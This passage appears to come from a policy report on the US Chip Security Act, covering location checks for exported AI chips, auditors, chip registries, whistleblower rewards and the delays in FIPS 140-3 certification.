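The duty would also cover exports on which BIS cannot impose licence conditions, such as H100s for an ordinary German cloud company. But it would not apply to chips inside the United States. If a smuggler bought servers in Texas and shipped them straight to China, the export would be illegal, but nobody would have been required to switch on a location check beforehand. The main requirement would not cover chips already abroad until someone re-exported or transferred them. The text also leaves out chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, ordinary central processors and most network switches. A manufacturer such as TSMC would have no duties under the mechanism requirement for chips that other companies designed.

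Two years after enactment, and annually for the next three years, the Secretary would have to assess whether stronger mechanisms are worth having. Each time, the Secretary would have to estimate the cost of defeating those mechanisms on a large scale. This estimate is useful because a method that works on one chip in a laboratory matters much less than one that a smuggler can repeat on 10,000. The Secretary could then require the stronger mechanisms within a further two years.

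### Complying without a mechanism on the chip

Supporters usually describe the Act as a tracking law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs it, told Eastland's readers that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged", and American Compass, one of the three conservative groups, describes it as requiring location verification technology. The June text requires a good deal less, because its definition of a chip security mechanism includes physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware. It lists these options:

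- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements from a company that all the chips are accounted for;
- delay-based location verification, using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

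The bill calls the company statements "attestations". A person signs them and the chip is not involved, so they are not cryptographic attestations.

Suppose Microsoft runs 2,000 H100s in its own building in Johor. It could count them twice a year and certify that all 2,000 are there and that it securely controls their operation, repair and disposal. If the Secretary accepted this, Microsoft would comply without installing anything on the chips. A smaller operator could get the same result by letting an auditor in to count the racks.

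For Microsoft this seems reasonable. The company has far more to lose from smuggling than to gain, and it presumably keeps track of such expensive equipment already. An audit of an obscure reseller is much weaker evidence, because it confirms only where the chips are on the day of the visit. An annual inventory would not have stopped the Malaysian smuggler in CNAS's account, who set up the chips for inspectors before shipping them to China. The June text requires "periodic" audits but sets no interval, and it lets the Secretary decide how much checking counts as reliable.

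The wording on company statements also has a gap. The statements may come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. But the condition about secure control of the chips mentions only the American company and its subsidiaries. A cloud provider in Singapore could therefore be approved as "reliable" without clearly having to meet the same condition. The final rule could easily fix this.

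The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, and a sensible rule would probably make heavy use of this power. It could require timed location checks for chips sold through resellers in Malaysia, where the checks work well, and accept inventories from large American operators in northern Poland, where the checks work poorly. Cost may lead companies to choose location checks even where the rule doesn't require them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found location checks to be the cheapest option.

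The final Act will probably keep this flexibility. Eastland describes the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and inventory monitoring does not require anything on the chip.

### Records, waivers and kill switches

The June text would let the Secretary verify the ownership and location of any exported chip and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, which would provide the legal basis for a chip registry. The Secretary could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. The July 2025 draft limited these demands to companies with an export licence or other authorisation, so it would have missed many of the resellers and data centres that know where the chips went.

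All of this is optional for the Secretary, as is the June text's rule requiring companies to report failed checks. The earlier versions made reporting compulsory, but only when a company obtained credible information that a chip had moved, reached the wrong user or been tampered with. Under the June rule, a company would report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. If the Secretary adopted it, the rule would cover a chip in Johor that stopped responding, even if its exporter had no credible information about what had happened to it. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, an early December Reuters article carried in The Standard, describes a duty to notify the government of suspected diversion. That is closer to the 2025 wording, so this provision is worth checking in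 the final text.

The Commerce Secretary could waive any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. To do so, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export control powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that the rules don't cover. Large exports of uncontrolled Huawei chips might justify a waiver, but a complaint from Nvidia about lost sales would not be enough on its own. Congress would get 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis, up from seven days in the July 2025 draft.

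The Act would not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, but it does not clearly forbid them, although news reports and summaries tend to describe it as ruling them out. Under the June text, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a chip will work). The same wording covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Another line preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A future Secretary who wanted a kill switch would struggle to base it on this Act but could still try to require one through the Export Control Reform Act.

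For now, the clause largely limits the Act to methods that are ready to use. It covers delay-based software checks and physical inspection, but not offline licensing or FlexHEG.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the chip industry publicly objected that Congress was about to require something that might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In a letter to the House committee, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, evaluate the technology with the industry before imposing any requirement.

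Nvidia had apparently gone further in private, telling congressional staff in 2025 that it could not build a way to locate its chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises a Semafor report. Nvidia reportedly argued that this would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to fool.

Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives reacted with something like "yes, of course we can do it". Infobae reports that, by his account, they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill and has an obvious interest in the answer, so his recollection alone is weak evidence.

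Nvidia's products are better evidence. By late 2025 the company had confirmed that its Fleet Intelligence software could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia can't easily maintain that country-level tracking is impossible while telling cloud providers abroad to install this software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

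It is still unclear how well the checks would work against an owner who wants to defeat them. Fleet Intelligence's customers cooperate, so experience with them shows little about how smugglers would behave. The claim that tracking is easy to fool is true of GPS but much less convincing for a signed and timed reply. Nobody has tested such replies at scale against a well-funded attacker. The trade associations therefore reasonably asked for an independent evaluation, even if "infeasible" was the wrong word. Their objection to on-chip mandates also applies more to the May 2025 bill than to the June text, which would let a company that distrusts the technology offer an audit instead.

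The commercial objection is harder to answer. Industry executives say that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals and hand business to Chinese competitors, according to *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. But six companies that track sensitive shipments, and might well win business from the bill, predict in a letter that it would make American chip companies more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). Predictions of how foreign buyers will react are mostly guesswork at this point, and the drafters included the waiver in case theirs is wrong.

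### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not stop it from working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, when his party will control both chambers of Congress. Infobae reports that operators of advanced processors would need a licence, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report on the same interview, says the chip would not operate at all without a valid licence. That requirement is essentially the second half of his May 2025 proposal.

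The plan resembles offline licensing, but those two descriptions differ on whether a disconnected chip could keep working. If the chip checks its licence only when it connects to a network, a smuggler might avoid the check by keeping it disconnected. A chip that cannot compute without a current licence would prevent this, but Ansari rated that design as still needing research. Neither account explains who would issue the licences, how long they would last or what would happen to a data centre whose renewal arrived late. The bill would also have to drop the Chip Security Act's assurance about kill switches, which might lose it some of the votes behind that 42–0 result.

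### Who would do the work

The June text gives the Commerce Secretary plenty of authority but assigns few of the eight tasks in full.

| Task | Who would do it under the June 2026 text | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting State, Defense and Energy | Which mechanism applies to whom, and how often |
| Certifying designs | Nobody in particular; the Secretary decides which mechanisms are acceptable | Who tests them, and against what standard |
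| Holding keys and approving updates | Nobody; the chip maker would presumably continue | Any outside control over either |
| Keeping a registry | The Secretary, who may choose not to | Whether one will exist |
| Running remote checks | The Secretary may verify locations in any appropriate way | Who runs the landmark servers, and what makes them "trusted" |
| Inspecting sites | Nobody in particular, although audits count as a mechanism | Who may audit, how often and at whose expense |
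| Enforcing | The Commerce Department, using existing export control penalties | What happens to a diverted chip that keeps working |
| Hearing appeals | Nobody; the text carries over existing limits on court review | How an owner could contest a failed check |

The Chip Security Act best covers setting and enforcing rules, both of which BIS already does. The Secretary must consult technical experts while writing the rules, and the proposed rule must explain how the requirements would work in countries with data localisation laws. Consulting experts doesn't produce a certified design, however. The trade associations wanted NIST to evaluate the technology first, but the June text gives NIST no specific role.

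The likely budget is modest too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which is based on the committee's March version of the bill, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 each per year, they would cost about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports. The estimate does not list running landmark servers, maintaining a record of every exported chip or visiting data centres among their duties. Either companies and their auditors would do most of that work, or BIS would need many more than ten people.

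## Who would track the chips and inspect the sites?

The ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would join BIS, which checks very little of what it licenses. BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the kinds of goods it controls, and it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Both figures come from *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, in which Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose handing much of the work to private firms. That officer covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries in the November rule's country provision.

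The obvious alternatives are the chip makers and accredited auditors. The chip makers already have most of the technology and the auditors could hire the staff, but both would be checking on their own customers.

### What BIS can manage

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full $450 million would be less than BIS needs, and they describe its technology as outdated. The money also has to cover everything else BIS controls, so AI chips would get only a share of it.

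A bigger budget does not guarantee that checks happen. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported on BIS's post-shipment verifications (end-use checks on goods that have already arrived) in China and Hong Kong. According to *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi 2026), the audit found that BIS managers did not consistently make sure that staff carried out the verifications, or that supervisors reviewed and approved the results on time. The inspector general recommended that supervisors follow each case from approval to closure and confirm that a bad result leads to an investigation, and BIS agreed.

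The audit also found that BIS verifies less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. The missed visits and late reviews are a bigger problem than this low rate, because a small random sample can expose large-scale cheating, but only if someone carries out the checks and reads the results.

BIS also gets leads from trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies that report their own violations, according to Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026). These leads have helped prosecutors break up several smuggling rings. But Feldgoise says nobody knows what share of all smuggling the known cases represent.

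### Nvidia's own tracking system

Nvidia already has a tool for part of the job. In late 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia was planning it as an optional software update that would time chips' replies to Nvidia's own servers. The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, works regardless of which software a customer uses to manage its data centre, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The program on the customer's server only reads data and is open source, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains, so customers can check what it sends.

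Nvidia first offered the tool as an option but has since moved to requiring it. In November 2026 it made enrolment a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, with Huang about to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers", the foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and would continue its own visits to customers' sites.

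TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the company would verify locations during an audit, and TechRadar adds that it disclosed no penalties for companies that refuse. Nvidia could still stop supplying those companies, which could hurt a cloud company that depends on new chips far more than a BIS fine. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

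The requirement that neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence misses many of the most likely smugglers, however, because a shell company that resells servers is not a neocloud. Lowyat.NET reports that Bloomberg recently found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server builder Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. The requirement would not have caught that customer if it never described itself as a neocloud.

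It is also unclear who would see the results. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips "for BIS audits", which suggests that the customer would provide the evidence when BIS asks. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. If that remains true under the new requirement, the customer could be the only one who knows about a failed check until an official asks.

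The system also covers only 100,000 chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

### Can Nvidia check its own customers?

Nvidia would be in a bad position to act as an inspector, even if everyone at the company is honest. It earns the same from a chip that stays in Johor, Malaysia, as from one that goes on to Guangzhou, China. Each time it reports a diversion, it may lose a customer and give Congress another reason to restrict its sales.

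Public statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, deserve some suspicion. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee contrasts his earlier claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" with recent indictments. The letter also repeats an allegation by Culper Research that more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year still depended on China, partly through smuggling. Culper is a short-seller, which makes money if Nvidia's share price falls, so its figure deserves some suspicion too.

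In November Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over suspected smuggling, saying that Nvidia had studied all its chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders can't repeat the count, so they have to take the word of a company that sold the chips. Nvidia may have counted correctly, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

There are good arguments for using Nvidia anyway. Only the chip maker can write the firmware, and it already holds the chips' identities. It also has some reason to find smugglers, because a seller that ignores red flags risks liability under the export rules. The new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, which might help a little.

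A sensible compromise would be for Nvidia to run the system without being the only judge of how well it works. BIS could receive the raw results directly, including any missing replies. It could also buy a few chips through ordinary resellers, enrol them at a false address and see whether Nvidia reports them. BIS or an auditor could operate some of the landmark servers, since the speed of light limits how quickly a chip can reply no matter who runs them.

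### What a landmark network would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. IAPS also gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. The lower figure is very unlikely to include a dense network of landmarks near every risky border.

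Either amount would be negligible for Nvidia but large for BIS. At the top of the range, one year would cost slightly more than the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to spend on the entire Chip Security Act through 2031. This is probably why Avellar and Grunewald assign the landmarks to the chip makers, despite the conflict of interest.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published the most thorough comparison of methods in September 2026. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and mailing chips to an inspector were not secure enough.

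The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of each of the two remaining methods and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. This makes sense because, once the landmarks exist, checking another chip costs almost nothing, whereas each inspection takes up a person's day. Still, Feldgoise warns that delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a follow-up, since a late or missing reply only gives BIS a lead that someone must then check in person.

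### How accredited auditors would work

Aarne and Grunewald want private firms to do the inspections. BIS would require importers of certain goods to hire an approved auditor as a condition of either a licence or an exemption from the licence requirement. The auditor would submit a plan for BIS to approve, make unannounced visits, count the servers, examine a few closely, and report any sign of diversion to BIS. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Candidates include the large accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV, which already check factories and cargoes worldwide.

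By their estimate, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of what the chips cost to buy. The arithmetic behind those figures is easy to check:

70 visits × 12 months = 840 visits a year

$2.5 million ÷ 840 visits ≈ $3,000 per visit

$2.5 million ÷ 0.005% = $50 billion, or $50,000 per chip

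Three thousand dollars seems reasonable for an auditor who drives from Kuala Lumpur to Johor, counts servers for a day and writes a report. It looks barely enough for a visit that involves an international flight or several days of opening racks. Aarne and Grunewald call their estimate an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods, but that seems optimistic for a service nobody has sold yet. Even at $10,000 a visit, inspections would cost only $8.40 per chip per year.

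BIS could not do this alone, because inspecting one million chips at that rate would take 840 of the roughly 1,500 checks it carries out each year for all goods.

The 95% figure holds only if a visit to the right site always reveals the missing chip. The auditor must also know how many chips should be there, which requires a registry or something close to it. Finally, the figure is for "a random chip", and Aarne and Grunewald assume that auditors visit larger sites more often, so most visits go to the places where most of the chips are.

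Suppose auditors chose sites strictly in proportion to the number of chips each one held. They would make 420 visits in six months, and the chance that a site received at least one would be:

chance of a visit = 1 − (1 − site's share of all chips)<sup>420</sup>

The Johor data centre, with 2,000 of the million chips (0.2%), has about a 57% chance of a visit. A small reseller with 200 chips would have only an 8% chance. The overall average could still be 95% if most of the chips were in very large data centres, but those mostly belong to companies with little reason to smuggle. A smuggler who understood the system would use small sites. Auditors can counter this by visiting new companies and resellers more often than their size alone would justify, at some extra cost.

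| Work | Published estimate | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware for location checks | Under $1 million | Chip maker |
| Landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Chip maker |
| Visits by accredited auditors | $2.5 million a year per million chips | Importer |
| BIS staff to supervise the auditors | 6 to 14 people, or $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year at the Congressional Budget Office's $240,000 each | Taxpayers |

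On these figures, auditing a million chips costs no more than the cheapest landmark network, which is hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that inspections are never the better option. CSET may have assumed more expensive visits, cheaper landmarks or more detections from the remote checks. Inspections would still become more expensive relative to landmarks as the number of chips grew, because five million chips would need $12.5 million of visits a year, while the landmarks would cost roughly the same.

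Based on the table, BIS might spend as much on overseeing the auditors of a million chips as importers spend on hiring them, although Aarne and Grunewald stress that their staffing estimate is very uncertain. They expect three people could set up the programme in two to five months.

### Who should pick and pay the auditor

The weakest part of the proposal is that the importer hires the auditor. Every audit firm would know that a data centre in Johor could switch to a different firm the following year if it disliked its auditor's questions.

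Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reports a randomised trial with 473 factories. Under the normal rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

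The researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

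The trial changed several things at once, so it gives only limited guidance on which of them a chip programme could leave out. Counting servers is easier than measuring smoke, which leaves an auditor less room to falsify results. But the underlying incentive is the same, and Aarne and Grunewald's outline does not remove it. BIS could punish an auditor who skipped visits, but an auditor could make every planned visit and still choose not to look closely.

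Copying the Gujarat rules would be fairly simple. BIS could assign auditors itself and charge importers about $2.50 per chip per year, the estimated cost of the audits, though it might need Congress to approve the fee. If BIS repeated one visit in 20, it would make 42 visits a year for every million chips, which even its present staff could probably manage. Aarne and Grunewald would also let manufacturers apply to become auditors, but BIS should refuse at least those that sold the chips.

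### Dummy servers

An inspection can fail even when the auditor is honest. In 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a large American server builder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

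The 2,000 H100s in Johor would typically sit in 250 servers of eight chips each. If the owner had sent 25 of those servers to Guangzhou and put dummies in their place, an inspector who only counted servers and read stickers would find nothing wrong. An inspector who opened ten servers at random would have about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of missing every dummy.

Attestation detects dummies much better, because a dummy with a sticker on it can't produce a cryptographic signature. A remote check could challenge all 2,000 chips in a short time, and the 200 missing ones would either fail to respond or respond from Guangzhou too slowly to pass. The smuggler's best excuse would be that 25 servers had broken down, and someone would then need to visit and ask to see them.

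The inspector can use attestation again during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming with a signed reply from a powered-on chip. To make sure the reply comes from the machine in the room, the inspector could disconnect the server from the outside network and send the challenge from a trusted computer plugged into it. Otherwise a dummy might pass the challenge to the real chip in China. The H100 can sign such replies, although Fleet Intelligence does not currently offer attestation for that generation.

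Site visits also compensate for attestation's main weakness, which is that keys can be stolen. An ordinary computer with the keys from 200 chips could send correctly timed replies, but an inspector would see that the chips were missing.

Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that the company name in advance everyone who will meet the inspectors, so that the inspectors can check their credentials at the door. The inspectors should also look for tampered labels, test whether the equipment works, and upload dated photographs to a BIS database. These checks are simple, but checks like them might have been enough to detect the alleged Super Micro scheme.

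### Asking for chips back

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check them and send them back. If a chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

The sampling works well with few requests. If 10% of a group of chips have gone to China, 29 random requests give a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 5%. The size of the group barely changes this result, so 29 requests would be enough for a single data centre or for every registered chip in Malaysia.

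The burden on owners depends on the size of the group. Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to normal maintenance and cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate the Johor site would replace about nine chips a year, so 29 requests would more than triple its workload. The same 29 requests spread over 100,000 chips in Malaysia would add little to the roughly 450 ordinary replacements needed each year. Random returns therefore suit a country or a large reseller's customers better than a single site.

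The two main sources disagree about how secure random returns are. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective, but CSET rejected what it calls mail-in inspections on security grounds. CSET's doubts seem justified for the basic version. A smuggler could fly a chip from Guangzhou to Kuala Lumpur well within 48 hours, or put the requested serial number on a different chip. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records should show where the parcel started, and would train embassy staff to spot swapped labels. Having staff plug in the chip and check for a signed reply would be safer still. Embassies would also need secure storage, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

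### How a chip registry would work

All of these methods work better if BIS has a registry of which chips should be where. An inspector can catch obvious cases without one, for example if a buyer has ordered 10,000 chips and the declared address is a small office. But random returns require a registry, because BIS would otherwise have no serial numbers to draw from.

BIS has little to start with beyond licence applications and export filings, which record what companies have shipped over the years but not what is in a given building today. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. They point to the logs kept under the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS has since abolished, as a model.

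A working registry might follow each chip through five steps:

1. The chip maker records the chip's serial number and public key when it leaves the factory.
2. The exporter adds the buyer and the approved site, such as the data centre in Johor.
3. When the owner installs the chip, a signed and timed reply confirms the entry.
4. If the owner sells or moves the chip, both sides report the change.
5. When the chip fails, the owner returns it or proves that it has been destroyed.

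The public key matters because anyone can print a serial number. Without the last step, a smuggler could report the diverted chips as broken. If the Johor site wrote off 200 chips in a year, when nine would be normal, BIS should ask to see them.

As a simpler first step, CNAS (2025) argued that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025), a company would have to notify BIS within a month of starting a transaction that moved more than 100 items classified under 4A090 to a new foreign location or owner, and BIS would keep the information in a database.

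The threshold would spare small buyers a lot of paperwork, but it would leave a large gap. The 4A090 category covers computers and circuit boards that contain the chips, so 100 items could be 100 servers containing 800 chips. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian example ordered 2,400 chips, which would fill 300 servers. Splitting those servers into three orders of 100 would keep each order just below the threshold, unless BIS added the orders together. A month is also plenty of time to move servers from Malaysia to China.

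### Who would keep the registry, and what happens on resale

The chip makers could easily identify each chip, since they already have the serial numbers and keys. But Nvidia often knows only the server builder or distributor it sold to, and AMD, its main American competitor, would keep separate records. Auditors would each know only their own clients. Of the three, only BIS could demand information from every company and punish false entries. The June text of the Chip Security Act would explicitly let the Commerce Secretary demand that information. The best arrangement is probably for the makers to supply the chips' identities and for BIS to keep the record of owners and locations, provided that BIS gets better computers.

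Such a record would most easily break down when chips are resold. Suppose the Johor operator sells 300 chips to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells them to a shell company, which ships them to China. The operator will probably report its sale if the rules require it, and the reseller might too. The shell company won't, so the record will stop at the last sale that an honest seller reported.

Even then the registry has some value, because officials know whom to ask. It would be much more useful if the last recorded owner had to account for the chip until someone else accepted responsibility. Car registration works roughly this way in many countries, where people who sell a car and forget to report the sale keep getting the parking fines. Under such a rule, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur would have good reason to find out who its customer was. Current export law gives sellers less reason to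 do so because it uses a "knowledge" test.

A rule like that would be difficult to enforce against foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think covering re-exports would require cooperation from the resellers and their governments, which may not be available everywhere. Malaysia, at least, seems interested in cooperating. To help prevent unauthorised re-exports, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to Lowyat.NET.

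### Paying people to report smuggling

Some of the best evidence will come from people rather than records. Someone had to build and label the alleged Super Micro dummies, and a warehouse worker may know more about a shipment than any landmark server could reveal.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to come forward. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports, keep informants' identities confidential and protect informants from retaliation. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The reward would be $3.6 million to $10.8 million on a penalty the size of Bosch's $36 million.

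The scheme would work best against large companies that can pay. A shell company with no assets can't pay a fine, so an employee who exposed one might get nothing, however many chips it had smuggled. The bill could also add to BIS's workload, because BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of every credible report and update informants every 30 days. Congress would provide no new money. Fines would fund the programme, so BIS would have to win some cases before it could afford to investigate many more.

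## Who would certify the hardware and hold its keys?

Registries, auditors and landmark servers all depend on signed replies from the chips, so somebody other than the chip maker has to check that the hardware works as promised. In the Johor example, three parties would want that check. BIS needs to know that the data centre's owner cannot fake a reply. The owner wants to know that the location feature will not expose trade secrets or customers' data. The Malaysian government wants to know that officials in Washington cannot use the feature to spy on the site or shut it down.

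A laboratory can answer BIS's question by trying to fake a reply. The other two concerns are harder to settle because a hidden function might respond only to a message that the tester never sends. Someone has to study the design and compare the finished chip with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says that few buyers can do this themselves, and that chip companies usually compromise on security testing because they are hurrying to stay ahead of competitors.

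### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

The closest existing American scheme is the validation programme for the cryptography standard FIPS 140-3. NIST runs it with Canada's cyber security agency. US federal agencies must use validated products when they rely on cryptography to protect sensitive information, so companies have a commercial reason to apply. A typical application goes like this:

1. The maker hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the product and its documents.
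2. The laboratory tests the product against published requirements and sends NIST a report.
3. The laboratory pays NIST's fee, and the report waits for a reviewer.
4. The reviewer raises questions, which the laboratory and the maker answer.
5. NIST issues a certificate, generally valid for five years.

The standard has four levels. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence. At Level 4, the product must detect an attempt to break into its enclosure from any side and respond by erasing its secret keys, much as a FlexHEG would.

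Nvidia's H100 already has a Level 2 FIPS certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice from Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the application. This gives BIS some independent evidence about how the chip handles cryptography. But a FIPS certificate covers only the cryptographic module, the part of a product that stores and uses keys. It would not show that a licensing throttle stops the chip, that a meter counts correctly or that the landmark server keeps accurate time. Nor would it rule out a hidden function elsewhere on the chip.

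The certificate also applies to particular versions of the hardware and firmware. NIST has quicker procedures for minor changes and security fixes, but a FlexHEG might need new firmware every three months, and some updates would change the rules it enforces. A better approach would be to certify the hardware and the small program that checks signatures, then review each set of rules separately.

### Can certification keep up with new chips?

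Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre chips, or a major upgrade, about once a year. Certification has been much slower. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, an archived copy of NIST's list of products in testing, shows that the H100 reached a laboratory in February 2024 and was still in testing in August 2025. By then, Nvidia had been selling the chip since 2022 and had already released its next generation, Blackwell.

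NIST's own review used to add most of another year. An Intel module that reached NIST in June 2025 spent 341 days there, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. In an October talk, Lawlor (2025), from the test laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. The programme had 236 modules in progress in late September and had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing them would have taken more than five years.

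The backlog has since shrunk from 279 modules in February 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*). Only 13 of the modules listed by name were waiting for a reviewer, and nine of those had joined the queue since 28 October. The other four, all from the memory company SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025.

Nvidia has benefited from the shorter queue. A security module for Vera, the processor it pairs with its Rubin AI chips, waited 22 days for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The review then took at least 51 days. By 30 November the module was no longer on NIST's public list, probably because NIST had approved it.

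Answering reviewers' questions can still take months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). More than six months later, NIST and the company's laboratory were still resolving comments on it.

The laboratory stage now looks like the bigger problem. NIST's *IUT List* showed 226 modules at laboratories on 28 November, some since March 2024. The oldest entries may be projects that their makers have put aside, so they are a poor guide to how long testing takes. Lawlor estimated that the whole process would take about a year for a simple product. At that pace, an AI chip that entered a laboratory on the day it went on sale would be certified at about the time its successor appeared, and a complicated chip could take longer.

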